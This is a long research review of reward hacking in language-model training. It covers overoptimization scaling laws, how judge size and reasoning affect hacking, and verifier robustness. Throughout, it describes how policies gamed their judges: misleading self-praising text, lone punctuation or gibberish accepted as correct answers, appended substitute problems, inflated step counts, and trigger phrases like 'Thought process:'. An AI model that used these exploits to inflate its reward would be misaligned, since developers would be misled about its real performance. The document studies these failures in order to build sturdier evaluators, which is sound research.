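$$R = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k).$$

With $k$ rounds, the peak is then $k$ times as high and $k$ times as far away. Two rounds would double the best reachable reward, more than the 73% gain from lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3. Gao and colleagues derived the formula from their fit and did not test it experimentally.

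Their set-up probably also makes the larger reward models look better than they are. In the 2023 version of the paper, they note that a synthetic gold evaluator can give only a lower bound on the damage, and that the underestimate probably grows as the reward model approaches the gold evaluator's size. The largest reward model had the same architecture as the gold evaluator and half as many parameters, so the two may well have shared some flaws.

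The reinforcement learning law also fits direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found this fit for DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of true reward. The law's error was half that of a quadratic curve. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, which is consistent with the idea that larger models generalize better.

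### Preference data as a limit on size

A lack of training data could limit the benefit of adding parameters to a reward model. In the 2022 experiments, reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. With more data, all of them improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons are equally robust, whether they reached that error through more parameters or more data.

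Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a ceiling on what a given amount of data can support. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A developer has $M$ comparisons, a KL budget $K$, and a share $p$ of all answers that are relevant to any one prompt. The gain in true reward is then at most

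$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

This is because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a prompt, and the best of $m$ random draws from a normal distribution exceeds the average by at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$. With $m = 2pM$, $\sigma = 1$, $p = 0.01$ and a large KL budget, the ceiling is 3.26 for 10,000 comparisons and 3.90 for 100,000, so ten times as much data raises it by only about a fifth.

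The ceiling applies to reward models of any size, but its derivation assumes that comparing two answers reveals nothing about any third answer. Real reward models use what they learned in pretraining to generalize from the answers they have seen, and a larger one should do this better. The formula is therefore better treated as evidence about the returns to data than as a strict limit on the returns to size.

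Aouad and colleagues used a gold evaluator with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 and selected the best of up to 8,192 answers. At all three reward-model sizes, peak gold reward grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which rises by only 40% over that 500-fold range. They only selected or reweighted existing answers, so the experiments don't show whether the pattern holds when the policy itself is trained.

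### Small gains on ordinary benchmarks

Gold evaluators are convenient but can share a reward model's flaws. Benchmarks with known answers avoid this problem. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train a policy with 9 billion parameters against reward models with 9 and 32 billion, with nearly identical training for both. The table gives the average score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. The policy scored 50.7 before reinforcement learning.

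| Algorithm | Answers per prompt | 9B reward model | 32B reward model | Gain from size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4 | 52.3 | 53.5 | 1.2 |
| GRPO | 4 | 52.0 | 53.6 | 1.6 |
| PPO | 16 | 53.0 | 53.6 | 0.6 |
| GRPO | 16 | 53.1 | 53.9 | 0.8 |

Going from a 9-billion-parameter reward model to a 32-billion-parameter one is 1.83 doublings, so the gain per doubling was between 0.3 and 0.9 points. That is small in absolute terms, but reinforcement learning itself added only 1.3 to 3.2 points. With PPO and four answers per prompt, training added 1.6 points with the smaller reward model and 2.8 points with the larger one. Sampling 16 answers per prompt with the smaller model gave more than half of that difference.

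The gains came mostly from reasoning tasks. With PPO, the larger reward model slightly lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. On AlignBench, which tests chat quality in Chinese, the smaller reward model did clearly better. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one may have overfitted to noise in the preference data. If so, extra size helps most where the training labels are reliable. Labels for mathematics and code are likely to be more reliable than chat preferences because the answers can be checked.

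The larger reward models improved scores considerably more in best-of-n tests, where they only had to select answers, than they did after policy training. During training, reward kept rising while most benchmark scores levelled off early. Hou and colleagues did not check whether the policy was exploiting the reward model or had learned all it could, so their results don't separate protection against hacking from the other benefits of a larger reward model.

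The benefit was also smaller for larger policies. With the reward model fixed at 32 billion parameters, the average gain on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% for the policy with 9 billion parameters to 1.9% for one with 200 billion. Larger policies start with higher scores and have less to gain, so the smaller gain need not mean that they exploit the reward model.

### Creative writing with judges of five sizes

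The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), which trained policies to write short stories. The reward models, or judges, were generative, meaning that they wrote their verdicts as text instead of producing a score. Answer-only judges immediately named the better of two stories, while reasoning judges wrote out their thinking first. All the models came from the Qwen3 family, with judges of 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters and policies of 0.6, 1.7, 4 or 8 billion.

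The gold evaluator was an answer-only model with 32 billion parameters. Raychev and colleagues trained it on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of unseen pairs. They then used it to label nearly 22,000 pairs of human-written stories as training data for the smaller judges. Answer-only judges learned to imitate the gold verdicts, while reasoning judges trained with GRPO and earned reward whenever their final verdict matched the gold one.

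The policies trained with online DPO. Ordinary DPO uses a fixed set of preference pairs, while the online version keeps generating new ones. At each step the current policy writes two stories for a prompt, and the judge picks the better one, $y^+$, over the other, $y^-$. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and the trainer discards the pair if the two verdicts cancel out. The update then reduces the loss

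$$\log\left(1 + e^{-\tau m}\right), \qquad m = \log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model. The margin $m$ measures how far the policy has shifted towards the preferred story, relative to the reference. Raising $m$ lowers the loss, so the policy becomes more likely to write stories like $y^+$. The constant $\tau$ (0.02 in the main runs) controls how soon the loss levels off, and a small value lets the policy move further. Since the pairs come from the current policy, it can discover and exploit a judge's errors much as it would in reinforcement learning.

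Every 10 steps, Raychev and colleagues saved the policy's stories for a fixed set of prompts. The gold evaluator compared stories from different points and different runs, and these comparisons gave each saved policy an Elo rating, as in chess. A difference of $\Delta$ Elo points corresponds to an expected win rate of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}.$$

The main summary of a run was the average of its five highest ratings.

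### What a doubling bought

Raychev and colleagues fitted these averages to the logarithms of policy size and judge size. Each doubling of an answer-only judge's size was associated with 136 more Elo points for the policy trained with it, and each doubling of a reasoning judge's size with 116 more. By the formula above, the policy trained with the larger judge would beat the one trained with the smaller judge about 69% of the time for answer-only judges and about 66% for reasoning judges.

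These are large gains, but equal gains in Elo produce smaller and smaller gains in win rate. If the trend continued, a policy would win about 83% of comparisons with a judge four times as large, and about 91% with one eight times as large. The first doubling adds 19 percentage points to an even chance of winning, the second would add 14, and the third would add 9.

The individual results change much less evenly with judge size than the fit does. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the top-five average for answer-only judges rose from 1467 at 4 billion parameters to 1513 at 8 billion and 1630 at 14 billion. For reasoning judges, it fell from 1488 at 8 billion to 1437 at 14 billion.

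| Change in judge | Doublings | Change in Elo | Elo per doubling | Win rate against smaller judge's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only, 4B to 8B | 1.00 | +46 | +46 | 57% |
| Answer-only, 8B to 14B | 0.81 | +117 | +145 | 66% |
| Reasoning, 8B to 14B | 0.81 | −51 | −63 | 43% |

From 4 to 14 billion parameters, the answer-only judges gained 90 points per doubling, a third less than the fitted slope. The fit also includes judges with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, where the gains per doubling were probably larger. Reasoning judges improved by about 160 points from 4 to 8 billion parameters, but the largest one did worse than the 8-billion one. A developer using the fit to predict the effect of the next doubling could easily be off by 100 points in either direction.

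Both the 8- and 14-billion-parameter judges were larger than this policy, so making an answer-only judge larger still helped when it was already larger than the model it judged. Making the policy larger helped even more, by an estimated 176 Elo points per doubling with answer-only judges. An 8-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge averaged 1645, against 1513 when the sizes were swapped. With reasoning judges, the larger policy and smaller judge averaged 1402, against 1488 for the smaller policy and larger judge.

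It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from protection against hacking. The six best configurations all peaked between steps 420 and 460, and the main runs lasted about 460 steps, so some policies may still have been improving when training stopped. In a separate set of runs with an answer-only judge, the smallest value of $\tau$, which restrains the policy least, gave the highest gold rating. This suggests that those policies had not yet moved far enough for more optimization to do harm. A larger judge may have given the policies clearer guidance without having to withstand much exploitation.

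Overoptimization was clearer with a reasoning judge. When policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, the policy's gold rating in one comparison fell from 803 at step 320 to 501 at step 460, while its rating by its own judge rose from 1808 to 1972. The two ratings are on separate scales, so only their directions are comparable. Larger policies also peaked earlier against this judge. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, and the two smallest peaked near the end of the run. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that policy size made almost no difference to the peak, although they measured distance in KL, while Raychev and colleagues counted training steps.

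### More accurate judges that trained worse policies

On fixed pairs of human-written stories, reasoning judges matched the gold labels more often than answer-only judges at every size. But when Raychev and colleagues trained policies with the two kinds of judge, the answer-only judge produced the better policy in seven of eight combinations of policy and judge size. The exception used the smallest policy, with 0.6 billion parameters. Across all eight, the answer-only judge's average advantage was 107 Elo points, a win rate of about 65%. The 95% interval for the advantage was entirely above zero in five of them. Policies trained with reasoning judges also declined more between their peak and the end of the run, losing an average of 130 points, compared with 60 for policies trained with answer-only judges.

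Higher accuracy did not always produce a better policy, even between versions of the same judge. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge every 50 steps of its training and trained a policy against each version. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.7% before training to 79.2% at step 250 and 82.3% at step 300, but the step-250 version trained a better policy than the step-300 version. Both versions had the same size, architecture and output format, so none of these can explain the difference. This is only one comparison, though, and the difference could be partly due to chance.

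*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reported a similar pattern, in which policies trained with moderately accurate reward models did best according to independent evaluators. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that this can happen when a more accurate reward model ranks answers correctly but scores them almost equally, such as 0.51 for the better of two likely answers and 0.50 for the worse. This produces the weak signal that Venkatkrishna and colleagues described.

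Razin and colleagues measured the separation between scores by the variance of the reward over the policy's own answers. They showed that the time needed for a fixed improvement is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of this variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum time ten times as long. Because the variance depends on which answers the policy tends to write, the best reward model for one policy can be a poor one for another. In some of their experiments, training on an imperfect reward model worked better than training on the true reward.

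This explains slow learning more directly than it explains hacking, and it doesn't fully apply to the story-writing judges, which only pick a winner. Raychev and colleagues suggest another possibility. Two judges with the same error rate can make mistakes on different pairs, and some mistakes change the policy much more than others. Judges also differ in which pairs they judge inconsistently, and the trainer discards those pairs. GRPO rewarded the reasoning judges only for their verdicts on human-written stories, so their reasoning may have become unreliable as the policy's stories grew less like those. The experiments did not test these explanations.

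These results also do not show that reasoning makes a judge worse, because the two kinds of judge were trained by different methods. Liu and colleagues first taught reasoning judges to imitate the gold evaluator's reasoning, and found that policies trained with these judges scored much better with the gold evaluator than policies trained with non-reasoning judges.

### How far to trust the Elo gains

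All the Elo ratings come from an answer-only gold evaluator of the same family as the judges, which were trained on its labels. If answer-only Qwen3 models share certain scoring biases, policies trained with answer-only judges could have an unfair advantage over those trained with reasoning judges. The larger judges might also have scored well partly because they resembled the gold evaluator more closely, a concern Gao and colleagues raised about their own set-up.

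A small audit with another evaluator gave little support to the reversal. Raychev and colleagues had a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories from the best answer-only and reasoning-judged versions of the 4-billion-parameter policy. The answer-only side won 42 pairs, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 63%. With 4-billion-parameter judges it won 17 of 40 (42.5%), while the gold Elo gap implies about 69%. With 14-billion-parameter judges it won 25 of 40 (62.5%), while the gap implies about 82%. The second evaluator used different criteria and judged each pair in only one order, but it evidently found much less difference between the two sides than the gold evaluator did. The audit did not compare judges of different sizes, so the gains from size have not been checked with a second evaluator.

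A policy could also lose variety and still be rated highly. When the policy and the answer-only judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories at the policy's peak began with the same line. The gold evaluator compared stories one pair at a time, so it could not penalize a policy for repeating itself across prompts. A reader of many of these stories might well call this reward hacking, although the policy's gold rating was among the highest.

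The figures of 136 and 116 Elo points per doubling are also less certain than they look. Raychev and colleagues chose the fit after seeing the results, and it uses six coefficients to describe 16 runs. It explains 95% of the variation in those runs, but they did not test it on new runs or repeat the training with different random seeds. They also used the same gold evaluator to pick each run's five best points and to rate them, which tends to inflate the ratings somewhat.

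## Does a larger judge prevent hacking, and does reasoning do more?

Raychev and colleagues' answer-only judges trained better story-writing policies than their reasoning judges did, but the two kinds of judge had been trained by different methods. Liu and colleagues compared judges of different sizes, with and without reasoning, that had all learned from the same gold evaluator. Larger answer-only judges delayed hacking but didn't prevent it. Reasoning judges appeared to prevent it, but the policies' outputs showed that the policies had learned to fool both the judges and the gold evaluator.

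### How the judges learned

The gold evaluator, gpt-oss-120b, gave scores from 0 to 9 to about 164,000 answers to a wide range of prompts. Liu and colleagues chose it partly because its written reasoning can be inspected. They avoided a Qwen3 model because all the judges were Qwen3 models, and a gold evaluator from the same family might have favoured them.

The answer-only judges, with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges, which went up to 8 billion, learned in two stages. In the first, called distillation, they imitated the gold evaluator's written reasoning as well as its scores. In the second, they trained with GRPO and earned the reward

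$$1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81},$$

where $s$ is the gold score, $\hat{s}$ is the judge's score and 81 is the largest possible squared error. A judge that misses by three points earns 0.89. The second stage mostly repaired formatting. After distillation alone, 5–10% of the judges' outputs were malformed, for example because they never stopped, and GRPO cut this to below 1%.

Three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) were then trained against these judges with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. The reward was the judge's expected score, so an answer received 7.4 if the judge put a probability of 60% on a score of 7 and 40% on 8. At intervals during training, the gold evaluator scored the policies' answers to 1,000 separate prompts.

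### Larger answer-only judges delayed hacking

By the end of training, most policies earned close to the maximum of 9 from their own answer-only judge, while their gold scores had fallen sharply. This happened with all three policies and all four judge sizes. Increasing the judge's size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, about three doublings, changed when the policies got worse but didn't prevent it.

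Liu and colleagues tried two ways of strengthening the 14-billion-parameter judge. First, the gold evaluator wrote a rubric for each prompt, which the judge used both in its own training and when grading the policy. On fixed answers, the rubrics raised the judge's agreement with the gold evaluator from 87.8 to 89.7 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. But the policies still hacked the judge in much the same way.

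The other attempt to prevent hacking was a KL penalty. The Llama policy still hacked the judge at all four penalty weights tested, between 0.001 and 0.1. Gao and colleagues had also found that a KL penalty brought no measurable gain in gold score.

### Reasoning judges seemed to hold up

Gold scores kept rising with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The 4-billion-parameter judge has less than a third as many parameters as the largest answer-only judge, and it agreed with the gold evaluator slightly less often on fixed answers.

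| Judge | Agreement with gold evaluator | Policies' gold scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B answer-only | 87.8 | Fell sharply |
| 14B answer-only with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell in a similar way |
| 4B reasoning, GRPO only | 85.1 | Stayed low while the judge's scores rose |
| 8B reasoning, GRPO only | 86.0 | Stayed low while the judge's scores rose |
| 4B reasoning, distilled first | 85.9 | Kept rising |
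| 8B reasoning, distilled first | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges in the table differ by less than one point of agreement, but the policies trained with them ended up very different. One judge was trained without distillation, so it never saw the gold evaluator's reasoning, and policies hacked it much as they hacked an answer-only judge. Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges also learned from verdicts alone, which may partly explain why the policies trained with them were worse. A Qwen3-4B with no special training as a judge also reasoned before scoring, and the policies trained with it improved only a little.

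Size still mattered among the reasoning judges. Policies trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge peaked higher and declined less than those trained with an answer-only judge of the same size, but they still declined.

The length of the reasoning mattered too. Liu and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b reason at low, medium and high effort, and trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on the reasoning from each level.

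| Effort | Average reasoning tokens | Agreement | Gain per doubling of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 | – |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 | 2.8 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 | 1.5 |

Doubling the reasoning length raised agreement about half as much in the second interval as in the first. In training, policies reached high rewards fastest with the low-effort judge and hacked it more severely than the medium-effort one. On average, policies trained with the high-effort judge scored better with the gold evaluator than those trained with either of the other two. The low-effort judge was trained on about a quarter fewer examples than the others, so its shorter reasoning may not explain all of its weakness.

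### What the high scores came from

The researchers inspected 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that it was no longer doing the tasks. It consistently wrote text that misled the judge about what a good answer would be, then claimed that its own answer was good. gpt-oss-120b rewarded these answers.

In early trials, Liu and colleagues had seen answers crafted to win high scores, so they had already instructed the judge to score such answers very low. They rewrote the grading instructions several times to target this particular strategy, but the gold evaluator still missed it.

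The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that was not used in training. In the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The policy has only 8 billion parameters, but it scored 89.6% on creative writing, just above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder technical prompts.

A second Llama policy did better there. It trained with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, and each answer's reward was the share of comparisons it won against other answers to the same prompt. The policy scored 86.2% on the technical prompts, while GPT-4.1's own answers scored 60.6%. It also relied on misleading text, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat requirements the policy had invented as the user's own.

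Like the answer-only judges' policies, these policies were hacking, but the gold evaluator, gpt-oss-120b, did not detect it. A developer who used gpt-oss-120b to choose between the two kinds of policy would have chosen these.

Liu and colleagues conclude that training on the gold evaluator's reasoning is essential for an effective judge, and that such detailed supervision may be better than supervising verdicts alone. Another explanation is that distillation copies the gold evaluator's blind spots along with its skills. An exploit that works on a distilled judge should then also work on the gold evaluator, whereas one that works on a judge trained only on verdicts is more likely to depend on that judge's own flaws. Both explanations fit the difference between distilled and GRPO-only judges, but the second fits the inspected answers better, at least late in training.

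Reasoning may still have given protection earlier in training. The researchers think the sudden rise in gold scores after 700 to 1,000 steps marks when the policies discovered effective strategies. If so, the slow gains before it could be real improvement, and a developer who stopped there might have a better policy than training with any answer-only judge could produce. Testing this would require scoring those earlier versions with an evaluator that the strategies do not fool.

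### How far to trust a gold evaluator that is a model

These results make a falling gold score more informative than a rising one. If a policy's reward rises while its gold score falls, the policy is most likely exploiting its judge. If both rise, the policy may be exploiting a flaw that the judge and the gold evaluator share. The finding that reasoning judges prevent hacking is therefore less secure than the finding that larger answer-only judges delay it, since the first rests on gold scores that kept rising and the second mainly on when gold scores fell.

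Raychev and colleagues' Elo gains also depend on rising gold scores. A second evaluator helps only if its flaws differ from the first's. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, which may be one reason the strategy carried over from one to the other. A panel of evaluators from several companies, like Mahmoud and colleagues', is therefore a better safeguard.

Checking outputs against an answer key removes the problem, because it doesn't rely on a judge that text can persuade. Wang measured hacking against known answers and found that the larger judge within a family was fooled less deeply, so the benefit of size also appears when the gold evaluator is not a model. For tasks without an answer key, the easiest safeguard is to read some of the outputs. For example, reading the Llama policy's reply to a request for an essay would have shown that it contained no essay.

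### Fine-tuning made one verifier more accurate and easier to exploit

A developer can also improve a small verifier by training it further for verification. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested this on mathematics in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. Their verifier has an easier task than Liu and colleagues' judges because it is given the reference answer and only has to check whether the policy's answer is equivalent, such as whether 45° matches π/4.

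Programs that check answers with fixed rules rarely accept a wrong answer, but they reject many correct answers written in an unexpected form. On the hardest of four datasets, the three programs tested accepted only 78% to 88% of the correct answers from a strong model. Huang and colleagues therefore ran such a program first and sent only the answers it rejected to a language model.

A reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters judged thousands of answers and was then trained on the judgements that matched GPT-4o's verdicts, about 20,000 of them. On a fixed set of answers that the program had rejected, the trained model accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49% before training. Of the answers it accepted, 73% were correct, up from 68%. Some of this gain may come from the prompt, because the fine-tuned verifier saw the original question and the untuned one did not.

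A policy with 7 billion parameters was then trained with each version of the verifier. Its best average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 57.3 with the untuned verifier, 55.6 with the fine-tuned verifier, and 55.0 with the program alone. After about 450 steps, the reward from the fine-tuned verifier rose sharply, while the reward that GPT-4o would have given fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single punctuation mark or a long run of meaningless text, which the verifier accepted as equivalent to the reference answer.

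GPT-4o is also a model, but here it had the reference answer, and its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on 1,000 examples. The benchmark scores, which don't depend on GPT-4o, also fell.

The fine-tuned verifier also failed on two other datasets, after about 400 steps on one and 200 on the other. On the second, which covers general science, the policy finished with 35.9% on a test of graduate-level questions, slightly below its 36.4% before training. But another fine-tuned verifier of the same size, general-verifier, was even more accurate and trained better policies than the program alone on all three datasets.

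### Testing verifiers with known tricks

Huang and colleagues also attacked the verifiers directly by replacing the policy's answer to each of 471 problems with one of 13 kinds of trick, such as an empty symbol, gibberish or a sentence claiming that the answer is correct. The table shows how often verifiers accepted six of these kinds. The first five rows are ordinary Qwen2.5 models that differ mainly in size.

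| Verifier | Average over six kinds of trick | Most successful kind |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 6.9% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 4.9% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 3.4% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 4.2% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Untuned reasoning verifier, 1.5B | 18.4% | 25.5% |
| Same verifier after fine-tuning, 1.5B | 22.4% | 35.0% |
| xVerify (answer-only), 0.5B | 0.1% | 0.4% |
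| xVerify (answer-only), 3B | 0.4% | 1.1% |

The average success rate fell by about half between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, but the most successful kind of trick worked slightly more often. Because a policy in training repeats whatever earns reward, the last column is probably the better guide to training, and by that measure larger models were no better until 72 billion parameters. The type of model also mattered. Across all 13 kinds of trick, a version of the 72-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics accepted 12.0%, ten times as many as the ordinary version.

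Even the good result at 72 billion parameters depends on which tricks the researchers tried. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), the same model accepted 60–90% of answers that consisted only of a phrase such as "Thought process:". GPT-4o accepted up to 35% of answers containing only punctuation. Judges trained on such empty answers accepted almost none. Fine-tuning can therefore make a judge much more robust if the training data include the exploits. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuning data consisted of ordinary answers, so they gave the verifier little training in rejecting a lone bracket.

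The tricks do not fully explain why the policy hacked only the fine-tuned verifier in training. The untuned verifier accepted gibberish twice as often as the fine-tuned one and empty symbols almost as often (24% versus 30%). Huang and colleagues suspect that their policies were too weak to find the untuned verifier's flaws. A stronger policy or a longer run might well have found them.

### An answer-only verifier that resisted hacking

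The most robust verifiers in the table were xVerify models, which give a verdict without writing out reasoning. The smaller one, with 0.5 billion parameters, resisted these tricks better than a general model 144 times its size. Huang and colleagues used the 3-billion-parameter version as the verifier when training a policy, and over about 550 steps the average reward stayed within 0.004 of what GPT-4o would have given. The policy's score on a hard mathematics competition was highest at the end.

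This seems to contradict the idea that reasoning protects a verifier. The researchers offer two explanations. The policy can manipulate written reasoning, since a misleading phrase in its answer can steer the verifier towards the wrong verdict. Training only on right-or-wrong verdicts may also teach a model to ignore irrelevant text.

The tasks also differ. Deciding whether two short expressions match takes little deliberation, and the reference answer gives the policy little room to persuade the verifier. Liu and colleagues' judges assessed open-ended answers without a reference, where reasoning can help more. The xVerify result comes from a single run, and xVerify differs from the hacked verifier in size and training data as well as format.

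Reasoning verifiers can also resist hacking in mathematics if the reward is well designed. *ScalePRM* (2025) used extra computation to produce training data for a verifier that reasons about each step of a solution. In some early versions, the policy appended a different problem to its answer, and the verifier graded that one instead. In others, the policy exploited the way the reward combined the verdicts on individual steps. If the reward includes the share of steps that are correct, a solution with one right step and one wrong step can raise its share from 50% to 90% by splitting the right step into nine. Even a perfect verifier would not prevent this, because all nine steps are correct. Neither problem was damaging in the final version, and its policy did better on competition mathematics than one trained with known answers.

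All the judges discussed so far stayed fixed while the policy changed. Liu and colleagues argue that robust judges will probably need updating, whether by training them on new exploits, revising their instructions or combining several judges. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) took a similar approach, training a judge to tell the policy's answers from reference answers and continuing to train it as the policy improved. Policies trained on that judge's signal alone matched or beat those trained with checkable rewards in arithmetic, code and chemistry. The paper identifies both the judge's capacity and its continued training as key to the result, which suggests that size and updating work best together.

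### Getting more from the same verifier

Developers can also get better scores from a verifier without changing the model. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, combined three methods in one formula. An attempt at a task receives the score

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{CK} \sum_{c,k} E_{ck}, \qquad E_{ck} = \sum_{g=1}^{G} q_{ck}(g)\, \phi(g).$$

$E_{ck}$ is the expected score from one evaluation on one criterion. The verifier gives probability $q_{ck}(g)$ to level $g$ of its scale, and $\phi(g)$ turns that level into a number. The scale has $G$ levels, and the verifier applies $C$ separate criteria and repeats the evaluation $K$ times. The experiment used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the verifier and measured how often a successful attempt at a command-line task scored higher than a failed one.

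| Method | Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finer scores | $G$ from 1 to 20 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| Repeated evaluation | $K$ from 1 to 16 | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| Split criteria | $C$ from 1 to 3 | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

Finer scores help mostly by breaking ties. In one example, Kwok and colleagues compared a good and a bad attempt 100 times. With whole-number scores from 1 to 5, the good attempt scored higher 12 times and tied 88 times. With expected scores on a 20-point scale, it scored higher 77 times and lower 23 times. A policy would learn more from the expected scores, but almost a quarter of the comparisons for this pair would teach it to favor the bad attempt.

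Finer scores alone do not stop hacking. Liu and colleagues also used the judge's expected score on a ten-point scale as the reward, and the policies still hacked every answer-only judge. Their rubrics split the judge's task into more specific requirements, but this did not prevent hacking either. This is only a partial test of split criteria, because the judge still gave one overall score.

A more basic limit of repeated evaluation is that averaging $K$ scores divides the variance of the random error by $K$ but leaves any systematic error unchanged. Averaging therefore makes both correct verdicts and working exploits more reliable. Suppose a verifier gives a hack an average score of 0.8 and an honest answer 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for each score. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the hack beats the honest answer 64% of the time with one evaluation and 92%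 of the time with the average of 16.

In these tests, using a more capable model improved accuracy more than repeating the evaluation did. A single evaluation was 80.1% accurate when GPT-5.5 wrote the reasoning and Gemini 2.5 Flash only supplied the score, compared with 77.5% for 16 evaluations by Gemini alone.

Kwok and colleagues used their scores in reinforcement learning only alongside a reliable reward. In a robot simulation, they added a score for progress to the simulator's reward, by default only for attempts that succeeded. The policy then reached a given success rate in roughly 1.8 times fewer steps. In mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter policy earned its main reward for matching the known answer, and the verifier's score for its reasoning had a tenth of its normal weight. Adding this score reduced training steps by about 10%.

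The small weight gives less protection than it seems to. When every answer in a group is wrong and equally well formatted, only the verifier's score distinguishes them. If the trainer divides by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO normally does, the weight cancels out and the verifier determines the whole update. The policy could learn to get higher verifier scores on problems it can't solve, although it would rarely gain by giving up a correct answer. The researchers measured how quickly the policies improved, not whether they exploited the verifier, and neither experiment trained a policy on the verifier's score alone.

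## Must the verifier be more capable than the policy?

A developer training its most capable model has no stronger model to grade it. The verifier will often be an older or cheaper model, and the policy may surpass it during training. Whether that is a problem depends on what makes hacking start early and become severe, which could be the capability gap between verifier and policy or the quality of the verifier itself.

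### What the two accounts predict

On the gap account, a policy hacks a judge once the policy is capable enough to find flaws that the judge can't detect. A fixed judge then protects less well against each new generation of policies, so the developer has to keep improving it to maintain the same level of protection. On the judge account, the judge's mistakes exist from the start, and almost any policy will find them if it trains for long enough. A fixed judge then works about as well against a strong policy as against a weak one, and any improvement to the judge lasts.

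| Change | Gap account | Judge account |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger policy, same judge | More hacking | No change |
| Stronger judge, same policy | Less hacking | Less hacking |
| Both stronger by the same amount | No change | Less hacking |

Most experiments on verifier size change only the judge. They can't separate the two accounts, because a better judge also changes the gap.

The accounts also overlap somewhat. *Variation in Verification* found that verifiers accept a larger share of wrong answers when strong models write them, so a judge's measured quality can fall as the policy improves, even though the judge hasn't changed.

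### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

Wang designed an experiment to separate the two accounts. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, first fine-tuned on 2,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. After fine-tuning, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems, respectively. The eight judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo-2 families, and stayed fixed throughout training. Wang tested 12 of the 16 possible pairings, with two to four runs each.

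A judge received a problem and a proposed solution, without a reference answer, and assessed whether the final answer was correct. The reward depended on how much more probability the judge assigned to "Yes" than to "No". Wang trained the policies with GRPO for 150 to 250 steps without a KL penalty. For each pairing, Wang set the acceptance threshold so that the judge accepted 80% of correct answers at the start of training. The fooled fraction $h$ is 0 when the judge accepts wrong answers at its original rate and 1 when it accepts all of them. The table gives the results for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy. The plateau is the average of $h$ over steps 101 to 150, and the last column covers the same steps.

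| Judge | AUC before training | Step at which $h$ reached 0.3 | Plateau | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 14 | 0.98 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 17 | 0.82 | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 49 | 0.37 | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 19 | 0.83 | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 23 | 0.67 | 76% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 13 | 0.99 | 99% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 17 | 0.85 | 89% |

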